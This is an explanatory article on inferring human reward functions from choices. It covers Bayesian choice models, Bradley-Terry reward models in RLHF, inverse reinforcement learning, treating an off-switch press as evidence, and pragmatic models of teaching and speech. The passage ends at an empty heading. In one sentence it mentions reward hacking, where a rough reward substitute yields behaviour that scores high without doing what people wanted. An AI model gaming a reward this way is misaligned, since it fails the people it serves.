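# Inferring Reward Functions from Human Choices with Pragmatic and Social-Learning Models

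## How a reward function is inferred from choices

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person values from what they do. Economists face it when they estimate demand from purchases, and AI developers face it when they tune a language model to the answers people prefer. Because values can't be observed directly, inferring them from behaviour requires an assumption about how values produce behaviour.

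*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example of how much the inference depends on that assumption. A robot watches a person walk past a lawn and stay on the pavement. It already knows that people may always use the pavement, and it has to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. If the person was just getting from one end to the other, the walk is only weak evidence that the grass is off limits, because someone allowed on the grass would still take the pavement about half the time. If the person knew about the robot and wanted it to get the rule right, the walk is strong evidence, because someone allowed on the grass would have walked on it to show the robot that this was permitted.

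The robot is trying to infer a reward function, which is a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how much a person values it. Here the function might give every step on the pavement 0 and every step on the grass either 0 or −2, and the robot has to find out which value is right for the grass. The chooser is the person whose behaviour supplies the evidence, and the observer is the person or machine that does the inferring.

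Some tasks have a known reward function, so it does not need to be inferred. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and reinforcement learning can train a machine by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where the reward is hard to specify. It is unclear how to write it in terms of the robot's sensor data, and a rough substitute often leads to behaviour that earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

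### Running a model of choice backwards

Suppose the observer starts with a list of candidate reward functions and some belief about how likely each one is. After a choice, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

P(reward) is the prior, the observer's belief about the reward function before seeing the choice. P(choice | reward) is the choice model, which gives the probability that a person with that reward function would make the observed choice. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate reward function and then rescales the results to sum to 1. All the assumptions about psychology are in the choice model, and the final probabilities sum to 1 even if those assumptions are wrong.

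The usual choice model is the Boltzmann rule (computer scientists also say softmax, economists multinomial logit). The probability that a chooser with reward function r picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the chooser had, c included. The rationality parameter β fixes how reliably the chooser picks the higher-valued option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the observer learns nothing. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. In the limit, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out, a choice becomes a hard constraint: the true reward function must rate the chosen option at least as high as every other.

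Two arguments lead to this formula, and they differ on where the noise comes from. In the economists' version, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) lays out, the chooser makes no mistakes, but each option carries some extra value that the chooser knows about and the observer does not. If these extra values follow a Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, the choices look random to the observer, in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a chooser who settles for good enough, making choices that fall short of the best by a set amount on average and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

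Both explanations give the same formula, so one set of choices cannot show which is true. An odd choice reflects a real preference that day under the first explanation and a lapse under the second. The Gumbel distribution is also partly a convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and note that a normal distribution would not give a neat formula.

The choice probabilities depend only on the product β · r, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Many applications therefore set β to 1 and include its effect in the scale of the rewards.

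### Two options: the Bradley-Terry model

With two options, A and B, and β at 1, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann fraction by exp(r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess players know a relative of it: a gap in Elo points predicts who wins a game much as a gap in reward predicts which option a person picks.

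If a person comparing two answers to the same question values A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the person picks A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3, the person picks A about 95 times in 100. Values of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1, because the probability depends only on the gap.

To infer the reward function, the observer works backwards from the choice. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, one in which A is better by 1 and one in which B is better by 1, each with a prior of 0.5. The person picks A. Multiplying the probability of that pick under each candidate by the prior gives 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.365 for the first and 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135 for the second, which rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. If the person picks A again, the probability of the first candidate rises to 0.88, and if they then pick B, it returns to 0.73. These figures assume β = 1. An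 observer who assumed that the person chose much more consistently, with β = 3, would have reached 0.95 after the first pick.

Nobody lists candidates like this for a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward function is itself a large neural network, the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic recipe: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The fitting step minimises a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities matches what happened:

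loss(r) = − average of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, a comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. The result is the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. In Bayesian terms, the developer starts from a flat prior and keeps only the best candidate, which discards the observer's remaining uncertainty.

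*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so the raw score does not measure absolute value. Developers have to judge a reward model in other ways, such as by how well it predicts comparisons they held back from training.

Christiano and colleagues used the same loss to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. The team added up the predicted reward over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. The plain formula makes mistakes almost impossible when the totals are far apart, but people make them at a fairly steady rate however obvious the answer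 is. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. With this change, a wrong choice when the totals differ by 5 adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, so it distorts the fitted rewards less.

The Bradley-Terry model is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rawat (2026) shows in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that direct preference optimization starts from the same formula, even though it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

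### Whole courses of action

Many choices only make sense as part of a sequence. A driver may turn off the main road to avoid the traffic ahead, not because they like side streets. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, handles such cases. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The Boltzmann rule still applies, but the value of a step is now the total reward the chooser can expect from taking it and acting well afterwards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined the evidence from an expert's actions with a prior to get a probability for every reward function instead of a single answer. The largest application Rawat and Rust know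 of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Ng and Russell's main difficulty was degeneracy, their term for the fact that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A function that gives everything 0 is one of them, since it makes all actions equally good. Rawat and Rust give a less trivial example, in which the reward is the logarithm of how often the person chooses each action in each situation. This function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it is generally not what the person values, so its predictions can fail when circumstances change. For example, rewards fitted to a driver could predict every turn on today's roads but fail to predict the driver's route once a bridge closes. Extra assumptions about the reward function rule out some candidates. Observing the same person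 in two environments that work differently enough also helps and, under conditions that Rawat and Rust describe, determines the rewards up to a constant.

### Corrections and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues extended the Boltzmann rule well beyond explicit comparisons. They argue that much of what people do around a robot amounts to a choice from a set of options, often unstated, and that people choose roughly in line with their rewards. They call this reward-rational choice. To use it, the observer has to supply the option set and a "grounding", which maps each option to a trajectory (the robot's full path over time) that has a reward.

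| Behaviour | Options the chooser had | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button, or leave it alone | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Leaving it: the path as planned |

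The same formula then covers every row, with the chosen option's trajectory in the numerator and the sum over all the options in the denominator. Switching the robot off is the least obvious case, because a button press has no reward of its own. But the person could have let the robot continue, so the press is a choice of the trajectory where it stops over the one where it carries on. Bradley-Terry applies with those two trajectories as A and B. If the robot treats the press as evidence of this preference, and not only as a command to stop, it has reason to avoid the same plan in the future.

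How much a choice reveals depends on the option set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person who compares two paths that both end at the goal, and picks the one around the rug over the one across it, reveals a dislike of crossing the rug but nothing about the goal. Demonstrating the path around the rug reveals more, since the person passed over every other path, including all those that never reach the goal. A correction falls in between, because it is informative about the rug but every corrected path still ends at the goal. The observer often has to guess the option set, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong inference, such as treating a person's failure to press an off button as a choice when they could not reach it.

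If each piece of evidence depends on the reward function and not on the other pieces, the observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind of behaviour gets its own β because people may be more consistent at some than at others. In tests where the robot could request the kind of feedback it expected to learn most from, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the better request early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. They add that a person's choice to use the off switch rather than give a correction is also evidence about the reward function.

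### Literal and pedagogic choosers

In every row of that table, an option's probability depends on how much the chooser values the trajectory it stands for. This describes a literal chooser, who picks what they value, with some noise, and ignores what an observer will infer. A pedagogic chooser picks partly or wholly to make an observer infer the right reward function. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), which dates from 2016, draws the same distinction between doing a task and showing it, and reports two experiments in which people changed their demonstrations when they meant to teach.

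A literal observer infers rewards by assuming that the chooser is literal, while a pragmatic observer, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot, assumes that the chooser is pedagogic. In the lawn example, suppose both observers start from even odds and assume that walkers never make mistakes. After seeing someone walk along the pavement once, the literal observer is two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits, and the pragmatic observer is certain of it.

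The Bradley-Terry model describes a literal chooser, whose probability of picking A over B depends only on the reward gap r(A) − r(B) and not on beliefs about who is watching. A developer who fits the model to people's comparisons builds a literal observer, whether or not those people were trying to teach. If someone slightly prefers B but picks A because it makes the point more clearly, their choice still counts as evidence that they prefer A.

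## Learning what others value from choices not meant as messages

People often act as literal observers. Suppose Alice orders lunch without meaning to tell anyone anything. If she chooses the only boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich, a colleague may conclude that she likes aubergine. The conclusion is weaker if that box is also the only one with a cookie, because she may have wanted the cookie. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, proposed that people reach such conclusions by assuming a model of how preferences lead to choices and using Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices.

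Their choice model is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, plus the assumption that the reward of an option (psychologists usually say utility) is the sum of the rewards of its parts. The box is worth the sandwich plus the cookie, so an observer can learn about aubergine from choices between whole boxes. Older theories in social psychology had no choice model and drew conclusions directly from features of a choice, using rules such as "the more a person gave up, the more they wanted what they took". Each rule is sensible alone, but the theories don't specify what to conclude when two rules conflict.

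### Why the rejected options matter

Suppose an observer watches a person choose between bags of sweets. Each kind of sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person. Before seeing any choice, the observer thinks each kind has a 0.4 chance of being worth 2. The person then picks a bag with sweet X over a bag with sweet A.

If X is worth 2, the chance of this pick is 0.73 when A is worth 1 and 0.5 when A is worth 2, which averages to 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64. If X is worth 1, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.41. Bayes' rule then raises the chance that X is worth 2 from 0.40 to 0.51. The same arithmetic covers other choices:

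| Bag chosen | Bags rejected | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | One bag with X and B | 0.40 |
| X and A | One bag with B | 0.45 |
| X | One bag with A | 0.51 |
| X | One bag with A, another with B | 0.56 |
| X | One bag with both A and B | 0.58 |

In the last three rows, the person takes the same thing and only the rejected bags differ. In the top row, the person gets X either way, so the observer learns nothing about it. A machine that stores what people picked but not what they rejected cannot tell these cases apart.

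Counting the rejected options can also lead to wrong inferences. Jern and colleagues give the standard example of a commuter who drives instead of taking a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus and the commuter still drives, their model infers a stronger preference for driving, although the commuter has turned down nothing new. Choice models that account for similarity between options avoid this mistake.

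### How closely people follow the model

To test the idea, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing one choice between up to five options. The options were bags of sweets for about half the students and sets of electric shocks for the rest. The students ranked the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the chooser liked X (or, for shocks, could tolerate it). The card they ranked highest for sweets showed someone choosing a single X over a bag of four other sweets.

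The model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 is a perfect match. The team had not fitted the model to the rankings. Both parts of Bayes' rule were necessary for this close a match. Ranking the sweets cards only by how likely someone who liked X best was to make the choice gave a correlation of −0.51, because a person offered a single bag is certain to take it whatever they like. Ranking them only by how surprising the choice was gave 0.74.

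The exact choice formula mattered much less. The correlation for sweets was 0.97 with normally distributed noise in place of the Boltzmann rule's Gumbel noise, and 0.96 with choice probabilities proportional to reward. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people invert some model of choice, but is poor evidence for the Boltzmann rule in particular.

The results for shocks are less clear. For 21 of the 39 students in that analysis, a single surface feature of the cards predicted the ranking better than the model did, though the best feature varied from student to student. Both accounts could be right. Jern, Lucas and Kemp's earlier report on the card task, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, suggests that inverse decision-making may describe the problem people solve while features describe how they solve it.

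The inverse model does better than rules of thumb when the rules conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A and gives up two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes a bag with only X and gives up two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more, but he may have chosen his bag for A. The psychologist Newtson tested a version of this case in 1974, and the rules available then could not predict which person would seem keener on X. The inverse model predicts that Rachel will seem slightly keener, and participants judged her so when Jern and colleagues repeated the test.

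A further experiment tested whether observers expect choosers to be perfect maximisers, who always take the option they value most. If they are, a repeated choice adds no evidence, because the first choice already showed which option they value more. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choosers whose choices would be equally strong evidence if choosers were perfect maximisers. In every pair, they favoured the chooser whose choices were stronger evidence under the noisy model, even when the pair differed only in how often someone had repeated a choice. But observers probably expect different amounts of noise in different situations. As Jern and colleagues point out, nobody expects a person to waver between $10 and $20, so a single fixed β is a simplification.

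Not all departures from perfect choice are random, either. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman note that people hold false beliefs, plan badly and change their minds as a temptation gets closer, which can mislead an observer who assumes they choose almost optimally. Observers can also learn from how quickly someone chooses. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly, and that faster decisions suggest stronger preferences. A system that records response times could use them the same way.

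### Tracking one person over many choices

One choice usually fits several different sets of values, so an observer has to combine many of them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people do this when the choices affect someone else. In their game the chooser picks one of two ways to give points to themselves and another player, who has no say. The simplest version of their Utility Bayesian Model gives the chooser's gain from picking A over B as

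gain = s × (own points in A − own points in B) + a × (other's points in A − other's points in B)

where s is the weight on the chooser's own points and a the weight on the other player's. The observer assigns a probability to every pair of weights on a fine grid, predicts the next choice, sees what the chooser does and updates the probabilities.

Suppose A gives the chooser 2 points fewer than B and the other player 4 more. A is then worth 2 more than B to someone who cares equally about both players (s = 1, a = 1), and also to someone who wants to lose points and doesn't care about the other player (s = −1, a = 0). If A instead gives the chooser 2 more and the other player 4 more, only the first person picks it. In simulations with 945 pairs of artificial players, the observer's estimate of a correlated 0.89 with the true value after 24 rounds.

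Stanley and colleagues then had 83 people predict the choices of four artificial choosers whose weights the team had fixed in advance. They scored each model by its total log loss on the participants' predictions, where lower is better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811. A version that never updated its beliefs scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058. The team also tried more than 15,000 models in which the observer sorts people into a few types, such as selfish or competitive, and the best scored about 8,470.

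With 160 predictions per person, a model that always answered 50% would have scored about 9,200. The versions without updating or without memory did worse than this, and the best model with types did only slightly better. The Utility Bayesian Model's score of 5,811 means that it typically gave about 65% probability to the answer a participant went on to give. That is clear evidence of gradual learning, but it leaves much of what individuals answered unexplained. Part of the shortfall is due to the team fixing the amount of noise in the model's answers.

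The formula with two weights is only one way to describe what people value. In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing for one another and predicting one another's choices. Stanley and colleagues used the results to compare 526 candidate reward functions, penalizing extra parameters. The best-scoring function has seven parameters: the two weights, a dislike of being behind, a dislike of being ahead, and three exponents that let large differences count more or less than proportionally. The standard formulas from behavioural economics ranked 255th or lower.

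The team ran this comparison without belief updating to keep the computation manageable, so it shows which formula best describes people's choices and predictions, but not which one they use to learn. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that the fitted parameters are right, so a machine could predict a person well with this function and still be wrong about parts of what they value. In simulations with 60 choices per person, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.8 for the weights on one's own and the other's points, but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents.

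Human observers also started with mistaken beliefs. On average, the students expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but their own choices showed the reverse. A machine that learned people's values from what others expect of them would pick up this error.

### When the reward is out of sight

Sometimes the observer already knows what the other person wants and needs to find out where they are getting it. A visitor to a food court can't taste other people's lunches but can see who sits down to eat and who walks on. Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) studied this with an online search game in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*. Players steered triangles around a screen and earned points while inside a hidden, slowly drifting circle. They could see everyone's movements but only their own score.

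Players have a reason to stop inside the circle and to keep moving outside it. The inference again uses Bayes' rule, but replaces the choice model with P(stops | reward), the chance that a player inside the circle stops.

Suppose players are in the circle 10% of the time and stop there with probability 0.85. If they stop elsewhere with probability 0.02, a player who has stopped is in the circle with probability 0.83. If they often pause for other reasons, and so stop elsewhere with probability 0.2, that probability drops to 0.32. The rule works even when players don't intend to signal, but the observer must know what successful behaviour looks like in that game.

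Hawkins and colleagues simulated groups that used this inference rule and groups that used simpler strategies: ignoring everyone, drifting towards the middle of the group, or copying a random player. A player's score was roughly the share of time they spent in the circle. Players who ignored the others scored about 0.15 in groups of any size. Groups that used either of the other two simple strategies stayed below 0.20 with up to six members, while groups that used the inference rule passed 0.20 with three.

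In the first experiment, with 682 participants, people playing alone scored 0.17 in the second half of the game and people in groups of six scored 0.23. The groups' score is higher than the simple strategies could reach, though not by much, since its 95% interval starts at 0.20. People also moved about half as fast inside the circle as outside it, as the rule assumes. They would have scored higher if they had used the rule perfectly.

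A smaller experiment tested copying directly by placing 28 people among computer-controlled players. The people tended to head for players that had stopped, but only when they were not scoring themselves. In a third experiment, with 454 participants, players could not stop, so people who found a good spot circled it. Larger groups still did better, which a fixed habit of following anyone who stops would not explain. The advantage was smaller when the scores were noisier. People settled for worse spots in those games, so their circling was a less reliable sign of a high score.

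### Watching or exploring alone

Everyone in that game wanted the same thing, but when people want different things, someone else's success may not help the observer. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) combines the two kinds of inference in a learner that first works out what others value from their choices, then gives more weight to people whose values resemble its own.

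Watching others also takes time, and *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, July 2026) examines when it is worthwhile. In the study's game, a player has to reach a treasure chest that may be behind a coloured barrier. To get through the barrier, the player needs an amulet held by one of several wizards. The player can search, losing 3 points per step and 5 per wizard, or lose 1 point to watch another character take a step. That character may know which wizard has the amulet, but may be after a different chest.

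Their Rational Mentalizing model compares the expected cost of searching now with the expected cost of watching first:

cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (cost per step × Tᵢ + remaining search costᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and knows, pᵢ is its probability, and Tᵢ is the number of steps the observer would need to watch to identify the right wizard or rule the hypothesis out. The observer calculates pᵢ from the character's moves so far by applying the Boltzmann rule in reverse.

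Suppose the player would lose 40 points by searching alone. If the character is heading for the amulet, the player will lose 6 points watching for the 6 steps it takes to reveal the wizard, then 20 points traveling, for a total of 26. If the character is heading elsewhere, the player will lose 4 points watching for the 4 steps it takes to learn this, then the full 40 searching alone, for a total of 44. If the two are equally likely, the player loses 35 points on average by watching first, and so should watch. If the chance that the character is heading for the amulet is only 0.2, the average loss is 40.4 points, and the player should search alone. The player repeats the comparison after every step.

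Ying and colleagues compared the model with three alternatives, each made by removing part of it. The Rational Observer includes costs but not reasoning about the other character's goals, the Mentalizing Observer does the reverse, and the Naive Observer includes neither. The team recruited 321 people for four experiments. The first had one knowledgeable character and one chest, the second had three chests, the third had two knowledgeable characters, and the fourth had one knowledgeable character and one novice.

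The full model reached a concordance of 0.89 on the number of steps people spent watching, while none of its three rivals got above 0.21. Concordance requires the amounts to match, not just the pattern. The team had set all the model's parameters in advance. In the last experiment, people sometimes preferred to watch the novice when its next moves would reveal more than the expert's. The comparison with the rivals is a weak test, though, because all three are reduced versions of the full model. Ying and colleagues argue against theories in which people only learn how reliable each source is, but they did not test one on this game.

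The full model also consistently underpredicts how much people watch. Much of the gap arises where the model predicts watching only one character, while people occasionally check the other too. Ying and colleagues suggest that people watch more out of curiosity, or because they doubt their own reading of the other characters. If doubt is the reason, the extra watching may be sensible, and a machine that followed the formula exactly would be too confident in its model of other people.

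### Choosers who know someone is watching

All these models assume a literal chooser. That assumption suits the card task, where the choosers were hypothetical, and the artificial choosers, whose weights never changed, but it is less safe when people play each other. Stanley and colleagues kept predictions private so that nobody could use them as signals, but choices were visible to a partner the chooser might meet again. They acknowledge that some choosers may have been more generous for that reason. When someone gives away points to earn a partner's trust, the model attributes the choice to caring about the partner's points.

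Ying and colleagues say that their model leaves out teaching and communication, including what people learn from others' words, and that adding them would not be simple. In the search game, for example, a player who wanted to help the group might stay in the circle longer than necessary so that others would notice, and in a competitive version a player might keep moving to hide what they had found. P(stops | reward) would then depend on what the player expected the others to conclude, and an observer would have to work out that expectation before learning anything from the stop.

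## How choosers and observers reason about each other

When choosers and observers reason about each other, their reasoning could become circular. Pragmatic models avoid this by starting with the literal chooser and adding one level at a time. The literal observer applies Bayes' rule to the literal chooser's probabilities. The pedagogic chooser then favours options that would lead the literal observer to the right reward function, and the pragmatic observer applies Bayes' rule to the pedagogic chooser's probabilities.

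Only the pedagogic chooser needs a new formula:

P(choice | reward) ∝ P(reward | choice)^α

Here P(reward | choice) is the probability the literal observer would assign to the true reward function after seeing the choice. The exponent α is the signalling strength. At α = 0 the chooser picks at random among the options that fit the reward function, and at α = 1 it picks each of them in proportion to that probability. When α is large, the chooser almost always picks the most informative option. Because x^α equals exp(α · log x), this is the Boltzmann rule again, with the logarithm of the observer's probability in place of the reward and α in place of β.

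### The lawn example, solved

As before, the observer starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, walkers never make mistakes, and a literal chooser who is allowed on the grass walks on it half the time. When the literal observer sees someone on the pavement, the weights are 0.5 × 1/2 for "allowed" and 0.5 × 1 for "forbidden", so the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3. Seeing someone on the grass would raise it to 1.

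Now take a pedagogic chooser with α = 1 who knows that the grass is allowed. Walking on it would make the literal observer certain of the truth, while the pavement would leave the observer's belief in the truth at 1/3. Weights of 1 and 1/3 rescale to 3/4 and 1/4, so this chooser takes the grass three times in four. If the grass is forbidden, the chooser still always takes the pavement. The pragmatic observer therefore compares 1/4 with 1 after seeing the pavement, and gives "allowed" a probability of 1/5. Further levels repeat the two steps:

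| Level | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is allowed | Observer's probability that grass is allowed, after seeing the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| First pedagogic and pragmatic | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/9 |

With α = 2, the weights at the first pedagogic level are 1 and 1/9, so the chooser takes the pavement one time in ten. The first pragmatic observer already reaches 1/11. In general, an observer's figure of 1/n becomes 1/(n^α + 2) at the next level. The earlier version of this example, in which the pragmatic observer was certain after one walk, corresponds to a very large α.

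Four pragmatic levels at α = 1 also give 1/11, so we cannot tell from this figure alone whether a chooser signals strongly or reasons deeply. The result also depends on the choice formula. Milli and Dragan mention a common variant in which the choice probability is proportional to e raised to the observer's belief, so an option that would convince the observer of the wrong answer still has a weight of e⁰ = 1. In the lawn example, this variant predicts that people walk on forbidden grass 34% of the time. After seeing someone take the pavement, the pragmatic observer gives a probability of 0.34 that walking on the grass is allowed, slightly higher than the literal observer's. The effect returns only if the modeller first multiplies the belief by a large enough number.

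### Teaching by example

The formula for the pedagogic chooser comes from research on teaching. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) used a Bayesian model to work out which examples a helpful teacher should choose and what a learner who expects help should infer from them. The teacher corresponds to the chooser, the examples to the options, and the concept being taught to the reward function.

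A useful example has to fit the concept being taught and also rule out the alternatives. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" could show 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Ho and colleagues point out in *Showing versus Doing* that someone drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to produce either set, but a learner shown the first would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

A teacher who knows exactly how the learner thinks should always use the best example. Shafto and colleagues prefer the softer rule with a finite α because it still works when the teacher has misjudged the learner. They set α to 1 throughout.

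Their simplest test is a game in which the teacher has a rectangle in mind and marks points as inside or outside it. When the teacher marks two inside points, the model predicts that they will tend to be at opposite corners. A learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the points, and a teacher who expects this will mark the corners. Students playing the teacher mostly did so. An outside point helps most when it is just beyond the edge, because it rules out slightly larger rectangles.

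### The rational speech act model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) applied the same idea to words. In their rational speech act model, the chooser is a speaker, the options are words, and the observer is a listener who works out which object the speaker means.

Suppose there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the model, the speaker chooses each true word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits, which is the pedagogic formula with α = 1. For the blue circle, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1, so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square"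 each fit two objects, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A listener who started with no preference among the objects therefore gives the blue square a probability of 3/5 after hearing "blue".

Frank and Goodman asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant. They measured the prior separately, by having people guess the object after an unknown word. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the bets on words and 0.99 with the bets on objects. The correlation for objects fell to 0.87 when they excluded cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. That is still a close match, and a fairer measure of the model, since a literal listener also gets the excluded cases right.

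The basic Rational Speech Act (RSA) model has three layers of inference, according to *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021). It can begin with a literal listener because words already have meanings, but an action such as walking across a lawn has no dictionary meaning. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts with someone who simply pursues a goal, without thinking about being watched. The action's initial meaning is what it would reveal about such a person.

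Speakers also save effort, and many versions of the model subtract a penalty for each word or phrase. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) illustrates this with a room that holds a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. A friend who mentions "the red one" probably means the desk, since they could have identified the chair more simply by saying "the chair". In the paper's formula, the speaker divides the literal listener's belief in the intended object by the length of the phrase, then raises the result to the power α. At α = 1, if one phrase is twice as long as another, the speaker is equally likely to choose either only when the longer one leaves the listener twice as sure of the object.

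### Cooperative inference

The levels can continue until adding another changes nothing. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) defines cooperative inference by two conditions. The observer's beliefs must follow from the chooser's probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the chooser's probabilities must follow from the observer's beliefs. A pair of strategies that meets both is a fixed point of the recursion. In the lawn example, the recursion ends with a chooser who always takes the grass if it is allowed and an observer who is always right.

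With uniform priors and α = 1, the calculation starts with a table of the literal chooser's probabilities, with a row for each option and a column for each reward function. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 gives the observer's beliefs. Rescaling each column to sum to 1 then gives the next chooser's probabilities, and the two steps repeat. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn iteration. Yang and colleagues relied on a proof that it converges for square tables that meet a certain condition. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extended the result to every discrete case, with any number of options and reward functions, provided that no row or column is all zeros.

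This reasoning can converge to more than one solution. For example, a walker and an observer could agree that walking on the grass means it is forbidden, and each would be responding correctly to the other. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations generally have several solutions and that choosing a starting distribution for the teacher is enough to select one. In reward inference, the starting distribution comes from the literal chooser, who never walks on forbidden grass, so this reversed meaning is ruled out.

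The lawn example converges slowly. After the literal observer, it takes another 49 levels to bring the probability of "allowed" below 0.01. Wang and colleagues explain that convergence is slower when some entries in the table have to shrink to zero. Here, that entry is the chance of taking the pavement when the grass is allowed.

Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that an observer who guesses in proportion to their beliefs names the right reward function. In the lawn example, this probability is 0.67 with a literal chooser and a literal observer, 0.80 with the first pedagogic chooser and pragmatic observer, and 1 at the fixed point. They prove that when there are as many options as reward functions, a probability of 1 requires exactly one way to match every reward function with a different option that fits it. The lawn example meets this condition because only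 the pavement fits "forbidden", which leaves the grass for "allowed".

The condition fails when people make mistakes. Suppose people walk on forbidden grass one time in ten. The literal observer's probability of "allowed" after seeing the pavement is now 0.36, and at α = 1 the recursion converges to 0.25. Rescaling the rows and columns never changes the ratio (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 9, which determines the end point. The average chance of a right answer rises only from 0.595 to 0.625. The most common model of a literal chooser, a Boltzmann chooser with a finite β, gives every option some probability under every reward function, so perfect communication is impossible at α = 1. With α = 2, each level squares the ratio, and the observer approaches certainty despite the mistakes.

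A chooser and an observer may also start from slightly different tables. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that the fixed point changes continuously with the priors and the table, so two people whose assumptions are close enough will still understand each other. How close they have to be depends on the case. If people walk on forbidden grass one time in a hundred instead of never, the end point for the lawn moves from 0 to 0.09. The result also assumes that both people are cooperating, so it does not cover an observer who mistakes a literal chooser for a teacher.

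Most applied models use only a few levels of reasoning about the other person. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' comparison, rational speech act models use one or two, and models of robots that learn human values use one. They argue that such shortcuts are often far from optimal and more sensitive to errors about the other person. But Ho, Cushman and colleagues say that such models get their predictive power within a few levels. Both claims can be true, because the best way to communicate may differ from how people communicate. An observer who learns from people needs a model of what people do, and people are unlikely to reason through 49 levels about a lawn.

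### When informing the observer has a cost

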